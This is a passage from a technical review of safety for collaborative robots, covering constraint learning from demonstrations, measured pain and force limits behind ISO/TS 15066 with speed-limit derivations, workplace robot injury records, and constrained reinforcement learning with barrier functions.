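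Their definition of a constraint covers both what a demonstrator must not do and what they cannot do. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 kilometres per hour, and the car's engine limits its acceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The method would report both in the same way, although only the speed limit is a rule that a robot partner should also obey.

### Why the learner forbids too much, and what helps

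Banning a path that nobody demonstrated always makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry point out that, without restrictions on the possible constraints, the likelihood is highest when everything that nobody demonstrated is forbidden.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) that deliberately treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner use only mixtures of the demonstrated paths. The method therefore needs no reward function, but it can perform very badly on a new task. Excess caution can also be dangerous in joint work. For example, if a robot helping to carry a table stops in a doorway because nobody has demonstrated the next step, its human partner is left holding up the other end.

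Kim and colleagues' remedy is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. If the mover later takes the longest route because the next delivery goes to a room along it, that route can't be forbidden. Their method sets up a contest between a policy $\pi$ and a constraint $c$, which gives each state and action a penalty:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \left[\, J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c) \,\right]$$

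$J(\pi, r - \lambda c)$ is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ earns after penalties, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training adjusts the policy to earn more than the demonstrator, and adjusts the constraint to penalise whatever behaviour earned the extra reward. With several tasks, each has its own reward and policy, but all share one constraint.

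The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten goals. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for doing so, and the learning algorithm had to infer the walls' locations. A constraint learned from one goal contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed, while learning one constraint from all ten goals approximately recovered the maze. The demonstrators were programs trained with the true walls, so they violated the constraint less erratically than people might.

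Kim and colleagues also show that recovering the constraint exactly generally requires as many suitably different demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves. They therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the learned constraint works well on average over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. Like the average return in the first section, this average could hide serious failures on a rare task.

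#### Proving that a place is unsafe

Another approach is to forbid only what the demonstrations prove to be unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator takes the most efficient safe path, or comes within a known margin of it. Every more efficient path that the robot could physically follow must then break some rule. In the three-route example, this proves that the most efficient route is forbidden and leaves the longest one undecided.

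Their method divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z_i$ a value $O(z_i)$ of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each demonstration and each cheaper path then adds a condition:

$$\sum_{z_i \in \text{demonstration}} O(z_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z_i \in \text{cheaper path}} O(z_i) \ge 1$$

The method uses an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns, to find values that satisfy all the conditions. To prove that a cell is unsafe, the method sets it to safe and checks that no solution remains.

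Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid that contains a U-shaped unsafe region. There are about 33.6 million possible unsafe sets before any demonstration. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner uses only the fact that the demonstrated cells are safe, and to three if it also uses the shorter paths that the demonstrator did not take. No further task could distinguish between the remaining three, because every shortcut through one of the two uncertain cells also passes through another unsafe cell.

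They also prove that the learner can be certain from such demonstrations that a state is unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the unsafe region's edge, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the system can move in one time step. For a container moving at half a metre per second with ten steps a second, that is a strip 5 centimetres wide. Knowing this strip is often enough to keep a robot out, since it has to cross the edge to get in, but it doesn't reveal how far the unsafe region extends.

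People rarely minimise their objective exactly. When Chou and colleagues recorded human steering in a driving simulator, they treated paths with an objective value below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and gave those between 90 and 100 per cent a probability of being unsafe that fell towards zero. The error in the recovered map was the highest in any of their experiments. Applying a method that relies on proof to human demonstrations requires a guess about how far from optimal people are. If the guess is too low, the method will mark safe places as certainly unsafe.

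A grid becomes unmanageable for a robot arm with seven joints. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid cells with shapes such as boxes, and the integer program finds their size and position. The program can then classify any state as certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided, even if no demonstration went there. A robot could ask its human partner about the undecided states. The other two classifications are reliable only if the chosen shapes can describe the real unsafe region.

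#### Learning without unsafe data

Some methods need examples of unsafe behaviour to find the safety boundary, but nobody should collect these while a person is physically working with the system. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates such examples in a learned model instead. The method trains a neural network on safe demonstrations to predict how the system moves. It then randomly changes short stretches of the demonstrated actions and uses the network to predict the results. If a changed version would earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as probably unsafe and trains the constraint to reject it.

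The reasoning is the same as in the integer programs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is correct if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact. They combine this reasoning with the condition that, wherever an optimal path presses against a constraint, the pull of the reward must exactly balance the push of the constraint.

In four simulated mazes, the researchers measured the overlap between the true and the learned unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received 7,000 steps of data that could include violations. For every method, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe, so the overlap tests whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, not whether it gets the size right. It therefore gives little evidence about whether a method forbids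 too much.

The planning test is more informative. Robots that planned with the new constraints spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time in unsafe areas, depending on the maze, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with the earlier method. They still reached the goal about as often in the wide and zigzag mazes, so staying still does not explain the improvement there. In a test on five simulated walking robots, violations fell by 35 to 97 per cent. However, the researchers trained the walking policies on a dataset that could contain unsafe behaviour, so only the constraints were learned without unsafe examples.

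The method also requires knowing the reward, which is a problem when the demonstrators are people. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a learned approximation, violations by one of the walking robots rose from about 15 to 89 per thousand steps. Training the approximation to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced violations to 67, but researchers can't provide that slope if they don't know what a person values.

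#### Keeping the uncertainty

Gaurav and colleagues mention Bayesian methods that learn a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single answer. In the three-route example, suppose that each of the two unused routes has a 5 per cent chance of being forbidden before the learner sees any trips. One trip by the middle route raises this to 14 per cent for the cheapest route and 6 per cent for the longest. After ten trips, the probability is nearly 100 per cent for the cheapest route and 55 per cent for the longest. Unlike the greedy algorithm's result, these probabilities change with the number of trips, and the robot can use them to decide which of the two bans to ask about. However, the initial 5 per cent is a guess, and the result for the longest route depends heavily on it.

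Gaurav and colleagues themselves relax a different assumption, that demonstrators never break the rules. Their method learns soft constraints, which have to hold only on average. If $c$ is the amount of some harm or resource and $\beta$ is the permitted total, the demonstrator's policy has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \beta$$

The learner alternates between finding the best policy under its current constraint and raising the penalty for anything that policy does that the demonstrator doesn't. In four small simulated tasks, its mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method that learns hard constraints. The researchers also applied it to recordings of German motorway traffic to learn which combinations of speed and following distance drivers avoid. The two comparison methods penalised more of the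 combinations that drivers used than the new method did. The true constraint for this traffic is unknown, so the result shows only that the new method penalised less of the recorded driving.

Limiting the average can be reasonable for energy use or wear, but it is a poor way to limit the force of contact with a person. Nine contacts at 50 newtons and one at 500 newtons average 95 newtons, so they would satisfy a soft limit of 100 newtons even though the tenth might injure someone. A soft constraint makes the learner more tolerant of careless demonstrations, but a robot that follows the constraint may make similar mistakes.

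### Corrections and stop signals

A person who works alongside a robot can also teach it by interrupting. If they push its arm away from a cabinet, the robot can compare what it was about to do with what the person made it do instead. This is more direct than a demonstration because the robot doesn't have to infer the alternative. Gaurav and colleagues list *Inferring and Assisting with Constraints in Shared Autonomy* (Mehr, Horowitz and Dragan, 2016) among the methods that learn from a single path. Such methods can work during the task, but a constraint learned from one path may not apply elsewhere.

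Chou and colleagues' conditions show why a well-timed stop signal is valuable. If the robot knows only that a path through ten unexplored cells is unsafe, it can rule out just one of the 1,024 ways of marking those cells safe or unsafe, the one in which all ten are safe. A stop signal that identifies one cell as unsafe rules out half of them. But people don't react instantly. If cells are 5 centimetres wide, a container moving at half a metre per second crosses five of them in half a second, so a stop half a second late rules out only one of the 32 possibilities for those five cells. People also stop a robot before it reaches the danger, when the unsafe cell is still ahead of it.

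The robot can learn from the button not being pressed only if someone was watching. Suppose a cell has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the supervisor always stops the robot at an unsafe cell when looking. If the supervisor looks half the time and the robot passes without a stop, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. A robot that treats every uninterrupted pass as approval will take more risks whenever its supervisor is distracted.

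When a supervisor stops a robot, the stop also shows what the supervisor believes is unsafe, which may differ from what is actually unsafe. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) is about the set of states in which a supervisor thinks the robot is safe. As Scobee and Sastry describe it, the method uses reachability theory to calculate a family of likely unsafe sets. Reachability theory is a way to calculate the states from which a system can still avoid a collision, given how it moves.

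For example, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 25 centimetres to stop. A supervisor who thinks it can brake only half as hard will expect it to need 50 centimetres, and will press the button when it is still 40 centimetres from the wall. If the unsafe sets differ only in the assumed braking strength, the robot has one number to learn, so a few stops may be enough. It could then avoid needless interruptions by keeping the distance the supervisor expects. But it should not relax its own limits for a supervisor who thinks it brakes better than it does.

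### Reading a partner's safety filter

Two agents carrying an object may each know of different hazards. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, show how one robot can learn about an obstacle from the way its partner avoids it. Each robot has a safety filter, a component that checks the planned action and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a constraint. Let $h(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, which is positive outside the danger zone. The filter chooses

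$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t)$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the planned action and $\gamma$ is now the largest fraction of the margin that the robot may use up in one step. For a round obstacle, the margin is the squared distance to its centre minus the squared safety radius.

The smallest change that satisfies this condition always pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle, so the difference between the planned and filtered actions gives the obstacle's direction. The obstacle's distance can also be calculated, because the filter uses exactly the permitted margin when it intervenes. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.2, the safety radius is 50 centimetres, and the filter slows the robot so that it moves 9 centimetres straight towards the obstacle, then the obstacle's centre must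 be 1 metre ahead.

In 100 simulated runs with two robots and two or three obstacles, this method found 90 per cent of the obstacles, reported no false ones, and averaged 0.1 collisions. A method that searched for an obstacle position that would reproduce the partner's action found 80 per cent but reported an average of 7.4 false ones. The first method worked well only when the partner reacted early. When the partner's filter acted only at the edge of the danger zone, the method found 19 per cent of the obstacles, often after the other robot had hit them. Nguyen and colleagues also had two four-legged robots, joined by a rope, walk round an obstacle and through a gap that only the rear robot had information about.

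The inference is harder when robots work together, because each robot also adjusts its action to keep the right distance from the other. A sideways step might be a reaction to an obstacle or to the partner. The equations then have one more unknown than they can determine, and the method chooses a solution close to its first guess. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this search converges, but because one unknown remains undetermined, it may not converge to the true obstacle.

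The method would be difficult to use with a person. The learning robot has to know its partner's planned action as well as the filtered one, and it can't see a person's original plan. The robots also take turns, so only one of them acts on private knowledge at each step, while people act on whatever they know all the time. The proof of safety also requires the robot that knows about an obstacle to keep an extra distance from it at least equal to the distance between the partners, which two movers carrying a 1.3-metre table couldn't do in an ordinary doorway.

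### When the demonstrator adapts to a partner

Most of the demonstration-based methods assume that the demonstrator acts alone in surroundings that don't adapt to them, which is false when the demonstrations come from joint work. Suppose the short route has the lowest cost of the three, but the robot takes a bend on it so wide that the person's cost for that route rises from 4 to 7. The person will now choose the middle route 67 per cent of the time, even if no route is forbidden. A learner that still uses a cost of 4 predicts only 24 per cent, so it will wrongly infer that the short route is forbidden. The robot will then follow a rule inferred from the effect of its own driving.

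To avoid this, the learner has to include the robot's behaviour when it calculates the cost of each path. This is still not enough if the person's behaviour is changing. Someone getting used to a robot may keep their distance on the first day and walk close to it on the fifth. The likelihood formula treats all their trips as independent samples from one fixed policy, so it would not separate early caution from lasting rules.

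If both partners adapt, researchers can model them as players in a game and assume they reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games From Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2026) infers constraints from demonstrations of such equilibria. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) also learns from recordings of agents reacting to each other, but it infers their cost functions instead of their constraints.

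It is hard to tell from demonstrations whether people are following a constraint or a preference. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) studies games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear constraints that all players share. An equilibrium under the constraints is also an equilibrium of a game without them, if each player's cost includes an extra term. So if two carriers always stay a metre from a wall, a rule or a shared dislike of the wall can explain their path equally well. A task in which passing closer would save a great deal of time can distinguish the two explanations, because only carriers who merely dislike the wall will move closer to it.

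People supplied the demonstrations in three of the experiments above: the walks round an obstacle, the steering in a driving simulator and the motorway recordings. None of them was working with the machine that learned from them. The motorway drivers reacted to one another, but the method treated the car in front as part of the surroundings. To tell a rule from an adaptation to the robot, researchers could ask the same person to repeat a task with robots that move differently. A rule about the cabinet should stay the same with every robot, but a detour made only because of one robot's wide turns should disappear with a robot that turns more tightly.

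## Measured limits on contact between robots and people

Researchers can measure some safety constraints directly, such as how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts, so a robot doesn't have to infer them all from demonstrations. Industrial safety standards already contain such limits. Designers of AI partners can use these figures, but the evidence behind them is thinner than a reader might assume from a table of limits.

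The limits apply to both force and pressure. Force, measured in newtons, is how hard the robot pushes in total, and pressure is that force divided by the area of contact. A 50-newton push produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre if it comes from a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 500 newtons per square centimetre if it comes from a corner of 0.1 square centimetres.

The limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. In sustained contact, which engineers call quasi-static, the robot presses slowly on a body part or traps it against something. Transient contact is an impact lasting less than half a second, after which the body part can move away.

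### Pain as the measure

Many of the figures are based on a study that the University of Mainz completed in 2014 with funding from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a probe against each place with steadily increasing force, and the researchers recorded the force and peak pressure at which the person first felt pain. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* adds that a rigid frame held the volunteers still, so the results describe clamping, not blows.

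The median threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger, but people differed widely. At the finger pad, the tenth percentile was 35 newtons and the ninetieth was 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference within the range tested. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a later study, found an even wider spread. At one body point, the ninetieth percentile of the pressure at pain onset was more than eight times the tenth.

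Pain is a convenient criterion because researchers can measure its onset in volunteers without injuring them. DGUV also regards the bumps that can still happen in shared work as unpleasant rather than injurious, so it needed a criterion for contact too mild to injure. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, objected that standards should grade severity by the physical stress on the body, not by pain.

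*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the limits, traces them to the Mainz study and to German recommendations from 2009, which divided the body into 15 regions and gave force levels with a low risk of minor injury. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) drew on both for ISO/TS 15066, its technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Both sources covered only slow contact, so for brief impacts the specification doubles the limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. The limits are higher for brief impacts because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

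Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, describes most of these limits as provisional. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. That claim is too broad, because *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces the pressure limits for clamping to the Mainz volunteers. But it is a serious criticism of the stiffness values, which engineers need to convert a force limit into a speed limit.

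Fraunhofer IFF has since struck more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and squeezed them with a probe to get better values. Its force limits for impacts are the 75th percentile of the forces measured. If those forces are the volunteers' pain thresholds, an impact at the limit would hurt about three-quarters of them.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers convert the force limit into a maximum speed before contact, because a robot can't wait for a collision and then limit the force. Zanella and colleagues present the derivation, which models the robot as a mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v_0$, the body part as a mass $m_H$ at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. Both masses are effective masses, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. For example, a forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2 kilograms because the upper arm and shoulder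 move with it.

The spring pushes hardest when it is most compressed. At that moment the robot and the body part move at the same speed $v_*$, and conservation of momentum gives

$$m_R v_0 = (m_R + m_H)\,v_* \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v_0$$

The pair now has less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The loss is

$$\Delta K = \tfrac12 m_R v_0^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12\,\mu\, v_0^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

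where $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. The spring stores the lost energy. A spring that pushes with force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$, so setting the two energies equal at the largest permitted force gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mu\, v_{\max}^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

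For a worked example, take the impact limits and stiffnesses that Behrens and Zimmermann measured: 250 newtons and 48 newtons per millimetre for the back of the hand, and 110 newtons and 25.6 newtons per millimetre for the breastbone. The robot is the Franka Emika Panda arm that Zanella and colleagues use, with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms. The ratios between their published speed limits imply an effective mass of about 0.6 kilograms for the hand. For the chest they imply at least 30 kilograms. The example uses 40, and any other value above 30 would change the result by less than 7 per cent. The reduced masses are then 0.54 and 4.87 kilograms, so

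$$v_{\text{hand}} = \frac{250}{\sqrt{0.54 \times 48{,}000}} \approx 1.55 \text{ m/s}, \qquad v_{\text{chest}} = \frac{110}{\sqrt{4.87 \times 25{,}600}} \approx 0.31 \text{ m/s}$$

The robot may approach a person's hand five times as fast as their chest, partly because the hand has a higher force limit and partly because it is light enough for the robot to push aside. About a tenth of the robot's kinetic energy goes into squeezing the hand, compared with nearly nine-tenths for the chest.

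The same formula shows how much the robot's mass matters. In the last column, the hand is trapped against a hard surface and can't recoil, so $\mu$ equals the robot's whole effective mass. The force limit is also half as high because the contact is no longer brief.

| Robot's effective mass | Free hand | Chest | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.68 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 5.545 kg | 1.55 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
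| 20 kg | 1.50 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The speed limit for contact with a free hand depends little on the robot's mass, because the hand's small mass largely determines $\mu$. For contact with the chest or a trapped hand, a robot ten times as heavy has to move about a third as fast.

In this model, the force peaks about 5 milliseconds after contact with the free hand and 22 milliseconds after contact with the chest. An AI partner that chooses an action every 100 milliseconds can't react in time, so it must already be moving slowly enough when contact begins.

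The limits in ISO/TS 15066 allow higher speeds for the same robot. Calculated from the figures that Zanella and colleagues report, they are 1.99 metres per second for the hand and 0.88 for the chest. The newer measurements therefore cut the permitted speed towards the breastbone by almost two-thirds. For the softer chest muscle beside it, the permitted speed is 0.57 metres per second, still well below the older limit of 0.88.

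### The present rules

In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. According to the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the revision incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that it keeps that document's contact limits unchanged. The limits are now in Annex M, which is labelled "informative", the usual term for guidance rather than a requirement.

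The new edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the robot, the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding equipment. Zanella and colleagues welcome the change, because people may believe that a light, rounded arm is safe whatever it does. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a screwdriver.

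The task program is part of the application, and a robot that keeps learning changes its own program. A safety check before installation may therefore not cover what the robot does a month later, unless a separate safety filter enforces the speed limit regardless of the policy's output.

### Where the formula goes wrong

A trapped body part is the most worrying case. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still calculates the speed limit as if the body part could recoil. In the hand example, this gives a force limit of 125 newtons and a speed limit of 0.78 metres per second. At that speed, a robot would press on a trapped hand with about 400 newtons, more than three times the force limit. To stay within 125 newtons, it would have to move at 0.24 metres per second. The error is largest for the neck, hands and arms, because light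 body parts benefit most from being able to move away.

The standard's estimate of the robot's mass is also crude. It adds the payload to half the mass of the moving parts, although the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow. A nearly straight arm is much harder to stop along its length than from the side. The more exact formula is

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^\top J(q)\,M(q)^{-1} J(q)^\top u\right)^{-1}$$

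where $q$ is the set of joint positions, $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $J$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point, and $u$ is the direction of contact. Zanella and colleagues applied it to the Panda arm at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace, in 20 directions at each point. The average speed limit for the chest rose from 0.88 to 1.55 metres per second, and for the hand from 1.99 to 2.21. The simple estimate is therefore usually too cautious. In a posture where the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, though, it lets the robot move too fast.

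Zanella and colleagues also argue that the permitted speed grows in proportion to the contact area. Behrens and Zimmermann's data suggest a much smaller gain. On the forearm muscle, the force limit was 118 newtons for a metal probe of about 2 square centimetres and 170 newtons for a foam one of about 7. The area was 3.6 times as large but the limit only 1.4 times as high. Behrens and Zimmermann also conclude that pain depends on how far the tissue deforms, so they increase the stiffness in step with the force. The two increases partly cancel in the speed formula, so the speed limit rises by only 20 per cent.

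Uncertainty about which body part the robot might hit lowers the speed limit far more than any of this. The Panda arm's average limit is 1.69 metres per second for contact with a person's lower arm and 0.22 for contact with the face. A robot that can't tell them apart has to assume it might hit the face. With the standard's mass estimate, the limit falls to 0.15 metres per second, and to 0.10 if the face might be trapped. Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot able to recognise the body part and the danger of trapping could often work more than ten times as fast. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying trials, the container moved at about half a metre per second, several times faster than the Panda's worst-case limits would allow.

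There is still a good case for simple limits. Zanella and colleagues acknowledge that the sensing technology isn't yet reliable enough for most factories, and that many small firms prefer a cheaper system. A mistake by a more sophisticated system could also do more harm. In the model, force is proportional to speed, so a robot that mistook a face for a forearm and moved at the speed limit for forearms would hit the face with nearly eight times the permitted force. A fixed speed limit doesn't depend on a camera, and an inspector can check it without understanding the policy that controls the robot.

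Collision limits, whether simple or sophisticated, don't cover the main risk of carrying a table together, because the two carriers are in constant contact through the table. A robot could stay below every pain threshold and still leave its partner with too much of the weight for an hour. Zanella and colleagues note that prolonged or repeated loads can strain muscles and joints, and that existing standards don't address this.

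### Frail people and children

The limits describe healthy adults of working age, and the standard is meant for them. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. It therefore doesn't cover a care robot that helps someone out of bed or a household robot that carries furniture.

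DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people, though designers may still use the limits because they are the best-known figures available. The finding that age made little difference also doesn't cover people over 66 or young children. If a person's pain threshold is half the usual value, the formula halves the permitted speed, but designers can't make that correction without measurements.

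Pain may be the wrong criterion for some people. Zanella and colleagues use pain thresholds as a cautious stand-in for injury thresholds because pain normally starts at a lower pressure. There were rare exceptions even among the healthy Mainz volunteers, who developed 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, about one in 750, after repeated testing. Fragile bones, thin skin or medicine that slows clotting could plausibly make injury below the pain threshold much more common. Someone with nerve damage may feel no pain until the harm is serious.

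Children are also shorter, so an arm that passes an adult's hips may be level with a small child's face, where the Panda's average limit is about an eighth of its limit at the hips. A push too gentle to hurt can still knock over someone with poor balance, so a care robot needs a limit on how far it may push a person off balance as well as a limit on force.

### What injury records show

The laboratory studies measured when contact starts to hurt, but injury records show how robots have seriously injured people at work. In the United States, employers have to report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, mostly resulting in finger amputations and fractures of the head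 and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly resulting in fractures of the legs and feet.

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 25 cases the person was caught in or crushed by running equipment. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the robots appear to have been conventional industrial machines without limits on force. Cutting the power before maintenance could have prevented many of these deaths, but a better model of human behaviour would probably have made little difference.

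Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85 per cent involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent of the claims but accounted for only 41 per cent of the cost. Overexertion caused another 21 per cent of the claims, and falls, slips and trips caused 11 per cent. Much of the harm around robots therefore came from lifting, awkward movements and falls, which a contact limit can't prevent.

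Suresh and colleagues classify 76 per cent of the claims as collaborative, but these did not necessarily all involve force-limited robots. The category covers shared tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, and most of the claims date from before ISO/TS 15066. The robot was in a cage in 14 per cent of all the claims, and in 55 per cent the description was too short to tell whether it was. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports another 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, more than 95 per cent of them in manufacturing.

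None of these counts can be turned into an injury rate for adaptive partners, partly because they are incomplete. The official coding system had no separate category for robots, so Layne searched written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and thinks some deaths went unnoticed. The OSHA reports leave out anything less serious than a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye.

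Without data on hours of exposure, even a falling total is hard to interpret. Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. Changes in the number of robots or in the work people did near them could also have affected the total. For example, if a region had 1,000 robots and 50 injuries in one year, and 3,000 robots and 75 injuries ten years later, injuries per robot would have halved even though the total rose by half.

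The Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long, which is rarely enough to tell whether a robot was repeating a fixed motion or adapting to the person. To calculate an injury rate, an employer would have to log the injuries, the hours of shared work and the version of the policy in use. Even a robot that had worked 10,000 hours without hurting anyone could still have a true rate as high as three injuries per 10,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who worked with it full time, about 2,000 hours a year, would be injured roughly every 20 months.

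## Keeping a learning robot within its safety limits

A robot that learns by trial and error has to respect limits such as the speed caps in the previous section, both while it learns and afterwards. Engineers can subtract reward for each violation, cap the expected number of violations, or check every action and block the unsafe ones. Only blocking can rule out violations altogether, and only if people move as the designers assumed.

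### Penalties and budgets

When violations are penalised, the robot maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $C$ counts violations and the designer fixes the penalty $\lambda$ in advance. Suppose that cutting a corner close to a person saves three seconds, each worth one point, and causes a collision one time in 100. If $\lambda$ is 100 points, the shortcut still gains two points on average, so the robot will learn to take it. The penalty has to exceed 300 points to prevent this, but the designer rarely knows the collision rate beforehand.

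In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) penalised a simulated robot each time an emergency stop took over. A penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid the stops but perform worse at its task.

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

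$J_R$ is the expected total reward of one attempt at the task and $J_C$ is its expected total cost, such as the number of violations. Most algorithms solve this through the Lagrangian

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[\, J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier, which training raises while the average cost is over budget and lowers once the cost is under budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, so a physical robot often needs additional safeguards.

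Even after training, the budget limits only the average cost, so it has the same weakness as the soft constraints described earlier. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of zero in 90 attempts out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. The multiplier responds only to the average, so training treats this policy as no worse than one with a cost of 10 on every attempt.

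Tetteh and Fleming therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of attempts. For five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, it was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also missed the algorithms' own target of keeping average cost within budget. The one that met it averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of attempts, and it achieved little of the task.

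Stricter constraints didn't help on the navigation tasks, because the reward collapsed before the worst tenth came within budget. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst tenth without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can be both safe and successful. Work beside a person may be more like the navigation tasks, since the person is often where the robot needs to go.

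*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires the constraint to hold at every time step, which is better for contact with people. A control barrier function turns such a requirement into a limit on each action.

### A barrier around a person

Let $d$ now be the distance between the robot and a person, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is the margin that remains:

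$$h = d - d_{\min}$$

As in the safety filters of Nguyen and colleagues, the margin may shrink only in proportion to its current size:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right-hand side never reaches zero, so a robot that starts with a positive margin keeps one. If the robot approaches at speed $v_R$ and the person at speed $v_H$, the distance shrinks at $v_R + v_H$. The condition then becomes a speed limit for the robot:

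$$v_R \le \alpha h - v_H$$

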